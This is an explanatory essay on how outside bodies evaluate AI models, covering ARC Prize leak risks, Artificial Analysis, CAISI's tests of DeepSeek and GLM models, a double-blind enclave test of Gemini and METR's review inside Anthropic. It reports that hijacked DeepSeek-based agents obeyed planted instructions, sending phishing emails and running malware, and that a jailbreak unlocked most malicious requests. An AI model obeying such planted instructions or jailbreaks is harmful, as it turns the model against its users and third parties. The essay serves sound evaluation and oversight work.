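Like other evaluators of commercial models, the foundation has to send its hidden questions to servers it doesn't control, so it calls the set semi-private. It requires every provider to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some puzzles may still leak over time.

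A leak would do more damage here than on FrontierMath, because solving the puzzles takes no expertise. At $5 per puzzle, a lab could pay people about $500 to solve the whole semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1.

The foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. Labs can train on the public puzzles, which should raise their scores on that set. If the semi-private scores catch up, the hidden puzzles may have leaked. But the gap also closes when models get good at both sets. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which leaves little room for a gap. Replacing the puzzles is a better defence, and the foundation aims to release a new version roughly every year. Faisal reports that it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027.

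The foundation can also refuse to test a model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, because Anthropic required some retention of customers' data. Anthropic began to back away from the requirement with version 5.1 in September. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pressure from business customers, who probably had more influence than a small non-profit. Refusing kept the puzzles safe, but it left buyers without a verified score for a major model at its launch. Hardware that hides questions from the lab, as in a later test of Google's Gemini, could let the foundation protect its puzzles and still verify a score.

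### Artificial Analysis and tests written by others

The foundation tests models only on its own puzzles. Artificial Analysis, which Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started as a side project in 2023, runs many tests, most of them written by others, on more than 500 models. It combines nine of these tests into its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

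Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts and generally scores single attempts, but some settings differ between models. It lets reasoning models write answers up to the maximum length their makers allow, and it uses a lab's recommended temperature if there is one. The firm retries a request up to 30 times if it fails for technical reasons. The judges on its own office-work test are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a mix meant to reduce any bias towards one lab's style.

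*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*, published in October 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. The test has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs it once, without tools, and another model checks each answer against the key. With 1,000 questions, chance could move the score by about 2.9 points either way.

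The older Claude Opus 5 scored 54.9 percent in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* evaluation, but it answered the original questions, so the 13-point difference doesn't measure progress between the two models.

Anthropic didn't choose the settings for the 68 percent score or decide whether to publish it. But the questions are public, and an outside evaluator can't undo any training on them by running the test again. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added a private test of office work to its index and gave more weight to held-out questions "to prevent gaming". HLE-Diamond now counts for 10 percent of the index.

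A lab that knows it is being tested could also give the evaluator a better model than its customers get. Cameron said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast Latent Space that, to guard against this, the firm runs its tests through accounts that don't use its own web domain, so the lab can't recognise the tester. It tells the labs about this "mystery shopper" policy, which may deter them even when the firm isn't checking.

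The ARC Prize Foundation would find it hard to test models anonymously. It needs a signed agreement before it sends a lab its hidden puzzles, and the agreement tells the lab who is testing its model. An anonymous customer gets only the ordinary data terms. An evaluator could use anonymous accounts for public questions and contracts for private ones, then look for signs that the lab serves a different model to each.

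Artificial Analysis is a business, and Cameron spoke of "all the labs we work with". Its home page names Anthropic alongside J.P. Morgan and the US Federal Reserve. Any income from labs would give it the same reason Arena has to avoid upsetting them. Its published methods make it harder to favour a customer unnoticed, but readers would also need to know which labs pay it and how much, as they can with the foundation's donors.

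### What a common harness gains and loses

If every model runs in the same harness, a lab can't raise its score by building better software around its model or by trying many prompts, so differences in scores are easier to attribute to the models. The foundation also uses a standard harness because it believes a truly general AI should be able to manage its own notes.

But the same software can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that throws it away tests them in a way they are seldom used. On ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, GPT-6.2 Astra is 20.5 points ahead of Gemini 4 Argon. When each model runs with its own lab's features, which is closer to what customers get, the lead is 2.5 points.

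A low score in a common harness is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, which is especially a problem in safety tests. Reporting both scores, as the foundation now does, solves much of the problem but means paying for every test twice.

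## CAISI and DeepSeek, a government testing another country's models

The ARC Prize Foundation needs a lab's cooperation to test a commercial model safely. But an evaluator can test a model without the lab's cooperation if the lab has released its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most leading Chinese labs release their models' weights, so the US government can test those models without asking.

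The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs these tests. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. NIST has since changed the abbreviation to CAISSI. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), and both belong to NAAIMES, the international network of such bodies.

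### How CAISI obtains the models

CAISI tests American models through cloud services. For Chinese models, it downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and runs them on cloud servers that it controls. DeepSeek therefore can't refuse a test, supply a special version or see the questions. The computers that run the American models receive the questions, including those from CAISI's private tests. There is no sign that any have leaked, but a leak would be more likely to help the American labs.

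CAISI guards against setup errors by using the developer's recommended settings and first trying to reproduce a score the developer has published, as NAAIMES advises. It did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This check is especially useful when the evaluator might want the model to do badly.

### The September 2025 evaluation

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measure performance. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. In December CAISI published scores on eight performance tests alongside those of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

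| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (computer security) | 36.7% | 65.6% | 66.7% | 42.2% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 40.0% | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 54.8% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.0% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 85.5% |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 82.2% | 87.7% | 83.8% | 77.7% |
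| GPQA (science) | 79.3% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 71.2% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.2% | 91.8% | 82.2% | 82.3% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6% | 91.9% | 66.7% | 72.9% |

Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly describes the computer security results, where the best American model led by 30 points or more, but on MMLU-Pro the lead was 1.2 points. DeepSeek V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 on both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model in the table with downloadable weights, on six of eight tests.

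CAISI found larger differences in security. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

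On cost, CAISI found that one American model was 35 percent cheaper on average than V3.1 at a similar level of performance.

### CAISI's scores beside the developers' own

DeepSeek had reported 66.0 percent for V3.1 on SWE-bench Verified, 11 points more than CAISI measured. OpenAI had reported 74.9 percent for GPT-5, 12 points more than CAISI measured, and Anthropic had reported 72.5 percent for Opus 4, 6 points more. CAISI acknowledges that it tends to get lower scores than others on this test, and suggests its prompts, agent software and token limits as likely causes. The gap was about as large for GPT-5 as for V3.1, so these three comparisons give little reason to suspect national bias.

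The choice of tests made more difference in 2026. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. But DeepSeek also estimated that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The disagreement was therefore smaller than CAISI's comparison suggests.

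In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro slightly outscored Opus 4.6 on three mathematics tests and one science test. But it trailed Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private puzzles (46 percent to 63) and on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language (44 percent to 60). Contamination of the public tests could explain part of this pattern. However, V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI describes as public, so DeepSeek may have made more progress in mathematics and science than in long computer tasks.

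CAISI gets its figure of eight months from item response theory, a method developed for exams. Each model i has an ability θ_i, each task j has a difficulty δ_j, and the chance of success is

p_ij = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j))

CAISI estimates each model's ability by fitting the scores of 35 models, and puts the estimates on a chess-style rating scale like Arena's. V4 Pro got 800 and Opus 4.6 got 999, so on a task Opus 4.6 solves half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 24 percent of the time. CAISI measures the lag as the time since American models first reached V4 Pro's level.

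A single ability score depends on the mix of tests. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, and ARC-AGI-2 was V4 Pro's only test of abstract reasoning, so that one benchmark had a large effect. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones where DeepSeek did worst, but a mix with more mathematics would still have produced a shorter lag.

### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

CAISI and AISI have since tested the hacking ability of a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. CAISI reports that it scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is broader and covers general ability, security and safeguards.

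CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. It rated the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. Comparing this six-month gap with V4 Pro's eight-month gap is risky, because the new table of scores does not include ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did badly.

Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 87.1 percent for Opus 4.8, and 41.7 percent on PortBench, compared with 60.7 percent. The two models were level on GPQA-Diamond.

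Z.ai's harness may explain some of the disagreement. According to the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai ran one test of its next model using Anthropic's Claude Code with a million-token context window. Z.ai also removed the benchmark's original pattern-matching checks for forbidden outside services. CAISI used a simple standard agent with the same token limits for every model.

Some of CAISI's choices helped Z.ai. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried had worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

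For the ability tests, CAISI ran the American models Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. For the safety tests, it switched those safeguards on, as they are for the public. Each choice is reasonable and CAISI discloses both, but no version available to the public earned both sets of scores. CAISI ran the Chinese models without added safeguards in both sets of tests, as they would run for a company that hosts them itself. It didn't test Z.ai's own service, which might do better on safety.

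### The interests of a rival government

DeepSeek doesn't pay CAISI, choose its test settings or approve its reports. But CAISI is part of the U.S. government, which wants American companies to win. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), one of CAISI's aims is to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first results as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI". Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman, hoped the report would win votes for banning DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

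The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with few refusals, calls the 2025 evaluation a "political hit piece". He argues that it blurs the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to servers in China, and running a downloaded model, which need not send data anywhere.

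Hartford is right about the data, but his point doesn't address the hijacking result, because an agent that obeys a malicious email is dangerous wherever it runs. He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. It included gpt-oss, though it left out Llama and Mistral. His criticism about political bias is stronger, because CAISI measured agreement with Chinese government narratives but not American ones, so it could find only one country's bias.

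National interest seems to have affected the choice of questions and the publicity more than the scores. CAISI has published results that help Chinese companies, just as Epoch published a low score for its funder's model. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match, on five of seven tests, which undercuts the previous year's message about cost.

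### Who can repeat the tests

CAISI's defenders usually answer the charge of bias by saying that nobody has to trust CAISI, because others can check its results. Its reports give the settings, token limits and agent software, and anyone with enough computing power can download the same DeepSeek weights and run the public benchmarks. The downloaded weights also stay the same, whereas a lab can change or retire a model that it offers only through its own service.

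This reply works better for the Chinese scores than for the American ones. Outsiders can't get the versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that CAISI used in its ability tests. They also can't see PortBench, the hijacking test or the questions about misuse. Hartford objects to such "secret benchmarks", but publishing the questions would let labs train on them. CAISI could answer part of the objection by letting a neutral body inspect its private tests without making them public.

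Other governments' tests offer a partial check on CAISI's results. Britain's AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, which matches CAISI's overall rating of the model's hacking ability. On longer exercises, it was closer to the older Opus 4.5. AISI concluded that the best open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI used its own tasks, so it did not replicate CAISI's test. Britain is also an American ally, and the two institutes work together.

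Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 in October and found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Evidence from inside China would be more persuasive, because a Chinese state body has little reason to exaggerate the faults of Chinese models. CAICT, a state research institute, has tested models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies and found serious safety risks, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But CAICT anonymised most of the results, so readers can't compare them with CAISI's model by model. Chinese companies take part through an industry alliance, and anonymity may be one condition of their cooperation.

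### What a government evaluator should document

Outsiders can use NAAIMES's 2026 guide to judge CAISI's work, whatever CAISI's motives. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 followed the guide's advice on two points. First, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. Second, in the main hijacking test, it kept tuning separate from final testing by choosing the strongest attack for each model on one set of cases and measuring that attack's success on another.

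CAISI used AI graders to judge whether GLM-5.2 had complied with harmful requests. The guide recommends checking such grades against human ones, but CAISI's report doesn't describe doing so. This criticism is more useful than a general charge of bias because CAISI could address it in the next report.

### NIST's tests on blind data

Another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, has started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme in which developers volunteer their models. NIST (2026) described it in a road map dated 24 July. NIST holds the test data in a closed environment so that nobody can train on it, and applies the same metrics and scoring to every model. The first three tasks involve analysing images, according to NIST.

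NIST publishes the evaluation plan but keeps the data hidden. It describes the scoring as a way to help developers understand how their models perform, a more modest aim than ranking models for buyers. Participation is voluntary, so a lab that expects a poor result can decline. DeepSeek could not opt out of CAISI's evaluation, because CAISI downloaded its weights.

A closed environment protects the test questions best when the model is moved to where the questions are kept, but a lab that keeps its weights secret may not agree to that. Singapore's test of Google's Gemini hid the questions from Google without giving the evaluators Gemini's weights.

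## The Gemini double-blind test, with questions hidden from Google and weights hidden from the evaluators

CAISI could hide its private questions from DeepSeek by running the downloaded weights itself. When a lab keeps its weights secret, either the evaluator sends its questions to the lab's servers, or the lab gives the evaluator the weights, its main asset, and risks their theft. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that labs have reason to limit access to weights even among their own staff, because of training costs and concerns about misuse and national security.

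In practice, evaluators risk exposing their questions to the lab. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark. Evaluators rely on contracts and on the lab's promise not to log their questions. Google thinks these safeguards work well. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says they "have long kept external test prompts confidential", but evaluators can't check this.

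In August 2026 five organisations announced a pilot designed to remove both risks. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. AVERI is a non-profit that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote outside audits of AI companies. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions about harmful content in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, provided PySyft, the program that coordinated the two sides.

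### AILuminate and its reserve questions

MLCommons' test, AILuminate, measures how well a chatbot resists prompts that invite dangerous or illegal answers. The first version has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons. MLCommons divides them into two sets of about 12,000, a practice set that labs can request and an official set that it keeps private and runs itself. A tenth of the practice set, 1,200 prompts, is public.

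Private prompts become less useful over time, partly because testing sends them to the computers of the company being tested. According to MLCommons (2026), thousands of harmful requests would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons arranges special access with each company before testing. Prompts also become less useful as models improve, because a prompt that every model handles safely can't distinguish a good model from a better one. MLCommons therefore keeps reserve prompts as replacements.

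AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed. In an ordinary test, a single run would have exposed them to the lab. If the double-blind method works, MLCommons could use the same prompts on several labs' models, which may be the method's biggest practical benefit.

MLCommons also reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a rating system for benchmarks, where the median was 5. It calls BenchRisk independent, but *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains that BenchRisk grew out of problems found in an earlier MLCommons test. Sean McGregor, who developed BenchRisk, also co-wrote the pilot's technical report and, according to *The Launch of AVERI*, is a colleague of Brundage. The score may well be right, but it comes from people close to the test.

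### How a sealed computer shows what it is running

The pilot ran in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents the computer's operator can't read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a temporary key, which it creates at start-up and destroys at shutdown.

Even with encryption, the evaluator needs to know which program will read its questions inside the enclave. It can check this through hardware attestation, a signed statement from the chip about the software it has loaded. As each layer of software starts, the machine calculates its fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key derived from numbers burned into it at the factory. Anyone can use the manufacturer's published certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

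The evaluator compares these fingerprints with those of the software it has agreed to trust, and sends its questions only if they match. It also includes a fresh random number in its request, so the operator can't reuse an old report. The design calls for public code, so that outsiders can rebuild it and check which code produces the fingerprints.

The evaluator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack enclaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes an earlier prototype on Amazon's hardware, mentions several, including side-channel attacks (inferring secrets from side effects such as timing). Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that a security researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to commercial AI providers and watched for anyone using them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to many providers,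 then disconnected three, one of which apparently ran models only in enclaves.

### From agreement to result

Cloud companies normally offer enclaves to protect a customer from the cloud company, but the pilot had to protect two users of the same machine from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with a classic puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, reports who has more and deletes everything. Each enters a number only after checking that the enclave is running that program.

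Testing a model is harder because both sides also have code they want to hide. The technical report sets out seven steps:

1. The lab gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, while the evaluator gathers its questions and test code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and checks them.
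4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a fake model or fake questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection and may black out secret parts of its code.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

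The sixth step raises a problem, since an evaluator can't review code that the lab has blacked out. The solution is to restrict what the hidden code can do. Any program is made of basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that aren't secret on their own. An OpenMined tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn how the model works, but it knows that the hidden code can't leak the evaluator's questions. The same rule lets an evaluator hide its methods from the lab.

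AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted both the prompts and the model's responses itself. Its staff then graded the responses, whereas AILuminate normally uses language models for most of its grading. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale numbers, according to a newsletter from MINT Research.

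### Where the pilot fell short of the design

Google runs Gemini on its own private software. Rebuilding the model from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code remained in the enclave and, according to the technical report, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". Google's side disclosed this to AVERI, which accepted it. But the guarantee that the lab's code can't send out the questions depends on checking all of that code, so AVERI had to trust Google about the part that wasn't checked.

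The attestation also gave less assurance than the design called for. An enclave is meant to spare its users from trusting the cloud operator, but here the operator was Google, the company under test, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because these require private signing keys.

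Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", which is a stronger claim than the technical report supports. The pilot protects well against accidental leaks, because readable questions never sat in Google's ordinary logs, where a data-collection team might have picked them up. Someone at Google would probably have had to tamper with the system on purpose to get them. This makes the pilot more secure than an ordinary test, though it doesn't fully protect against a dishonest lab.

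The fingerprints also don't show which model AVERI tested, because they cover only the software and the lab uploads the weights separately. A lab could upload a more cautious version than its customers get, much as Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena. Nothing suggests that Google did this. An evaluator could guard against it by sending the same harmless questions to the enclave and the public service, with randomness turned off, and comparing the answers.

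The pilot was also small. The parties call Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite "frontier class", but that overstates its standing. It was the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, 13 months before the announcement. Flash-Lite ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip. The largest models need many chips working together, so an enclave for one of them would also have to protect the connections between chips.

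### The 2024 trial and the cost in staff time

OpenMined had tried a simpler version in 2024 with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe this trial run in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither side risked anything secret, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions.

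| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with secret weights |
| Questions | Five rows of public data | AILuminate reserve prompts and Singapore's private prompts |
| Cloud operator | Microsoft | Google |
| Who verified the hardware report | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |
| Code | Open to both sides | Partly hidden, and not all checked |

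The 2026 pilot was much more realistic because both sides had something to lose. But the 2024 trial was better set up for verification, since neither Microsoft nor NVIDIA was the lab or the evaluator. A future test could combine the two by running a secret model on a cloud that the lab doesn't own. Google might hesitate to put Gemini's weights on a competitor's machines, although a lab that trusts enclaves to protect its weights should be less reluctant.

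Enclaves add under 5 percent to the computing required, according to the technical report, although this is NVIDIA's figure for the chip and not a measurement from the pilot. In 2024 the two sides needed 28 minutes and 3 seconds to agree on a test and run it, even with everyone on the same call. The machines accounted for only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people for the rest. The total excludes the work of setting up the computers, and the participants had no real secrets to argue over.

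Trask and colleagues' report on the 2026 pilot has 30 authors, half of them affiliated with Google. They give no staff hours, but they name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. They hope that checking an enclave will one day be as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. Until then, a university group may find it harder to pay for the legal work than for the computing.

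### Control, money and publication

The method mainly controls who can see the test. It would be especially useful to government bodies such as CAISI when they test American models with private questions. It does less to stop labs from training for the test. MLCommons designed the practice set to be statistically equivalent to the official one, so a lab that trained on practice prompts against MLCommons's advice could raise its score without seeing any hidden questions.

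Google also had some connection to the writing of the test. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists Google and Google DeepMind, along with AVERI and many rival labs, in the AILuminate working group, which defined the hazards and what counts as an unsafe answer. But outside suppliers wrote the prompts under confidentiality agreements, and MLCommons didn't share them widely with the group. Singapore's institute avoided most of this connection to Google by bringing its own prompts.

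AVERI supplied the prompts and graded the answers, while Google supplied the software that ran the model. Both sides must approve anything that runs, so a lab can refuse a test it dislikes. Google couldn't see the answers, so it couldn't object if AVERI graded a safe one as unsafe. A second evaluator could check the grades without showing them to the lab.

MINT Research quotes Brundage saying that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work". AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but it accepts model credits from them, including from Google DeepMind. OpenMined has closer ties to Google, which it names among its early funders. Andrew Trask, the technical report's lead author, lists both organisations as affiliations. These ties matter because OpenMined's software checks the hidden code, so an evaluator with no tie to either organisation would do well to have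 someone else inspect that software.

The two sides decide who receives the result, and the software carries out their decision. The enclave can't make anyone publish the result. In this case, Google received AVERI's confidential report, and the public received a description of the method but no safety score for Gemini.

The need to keep the questions and weights secret justifies the enclave but not withholding the score, since an overall score would reveal neither. Withholding it was still defensible in this case, because the pilot was meant to test the method, and a score from a small test of an old model would reveal little about Google's current products. Brundage also describes AVERI as a research institute that runs pilot audits, not as a regular auditor. But if later tests also withhold their scores, a lab could learn that its model had done badly and say nothing.

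The lab and the evaluator could prevent this by agreeing before the test, when neither knows the result, that it will be published. The ARC Prize Foundation's 30-day deadline works similarly. The double-blind procedure already requires both sides to agree, before the enclave starts the test, on who will receive the result, so they could agree on publication at the same time.

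## METR at Anthropic, an unpaid outside evaluator working inside the company

In the Gemini pilot, software kept the lab and the evaluator from seeing each other's secrets. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic instead let staff from METR, the non-profit whose findings appear in its model cards, read confidential data about its research and question the people who produced it. Anthropic then decided which details METR could publish.

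METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. An outsider can't learn this by testing public models, because the answer depends on unreleased models and on how a lab's researchers work. If models help build their successors, a lab could advance faster than outsiders or its own safety staff can follow.

### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

Anthropic invited METR to do the work, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) that the work lasted from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

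METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for research and engineering. The tokens therefore benefit METR beyond the evaluations, though they tie it to the labs much less than a fee would.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's own list of the data, which covered several stages of training, the computing power spent on each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing figures and employee surveys. One useful item was the date when most of Anthropic's employees got access to each model, because a model can speed up research inside the company long before its public launch, or even if it is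 never launched.

But Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR examined records and did not run tests.

Two weeks before the work ended, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced wider access for a METR team. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, says the team has six members, with company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The report's headline adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analyses. People in the field call such outsiders embedded evaluators.

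### Twice as fast, by Anthropic's own index

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where it is clear what counts as success. METR called it highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 times or 3 times.

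The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that Anthropic's models improved on this index 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval reflects uncertainty under one method. When METR tried other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (almost no acceleration) to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may have been too low, in which case 1.9 probably exaggerates the change, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

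METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR was much less sure of the 80 percent figure, and thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

A bigger limitation is that both the index and the scores for unreleased models came from Anthropic. METR chose how to analyse the scores and could ask what they meant, but it could not run those models itself. If Anthropic had used a better harness for its newer models, or trained them more closely on the skills in the index, METR's ratio of 1.9 would include that effect.

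The internal scores still raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure in one of Anthropic's system cards, to 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone could argue this from the public models alone.

It is unclear which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding of faster progress might attract investors but also regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called in September for the whole industry to slow down.

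### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's account. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it removed the details because they could help other developers move faster.

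METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the argument has gaps. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't check that finding themselves.

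Without such a notice, readers would have assumed that they were seeing all the evidence. But the notice doesn't let them check the rest. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to combine it. Another evaluator could read the same files and reach a different conclusion.

Anthropic could let a second outside team examine the unredacted evidence without making any of it public. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, though he wanted fewer, and suggests that Congress demand the full version.

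### Whether METR can disagree with Anthropic

METR has criticised Anthropic in public, although it needs Anthropic's invitation and so has a reason to be polite. In its Risk Report for February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

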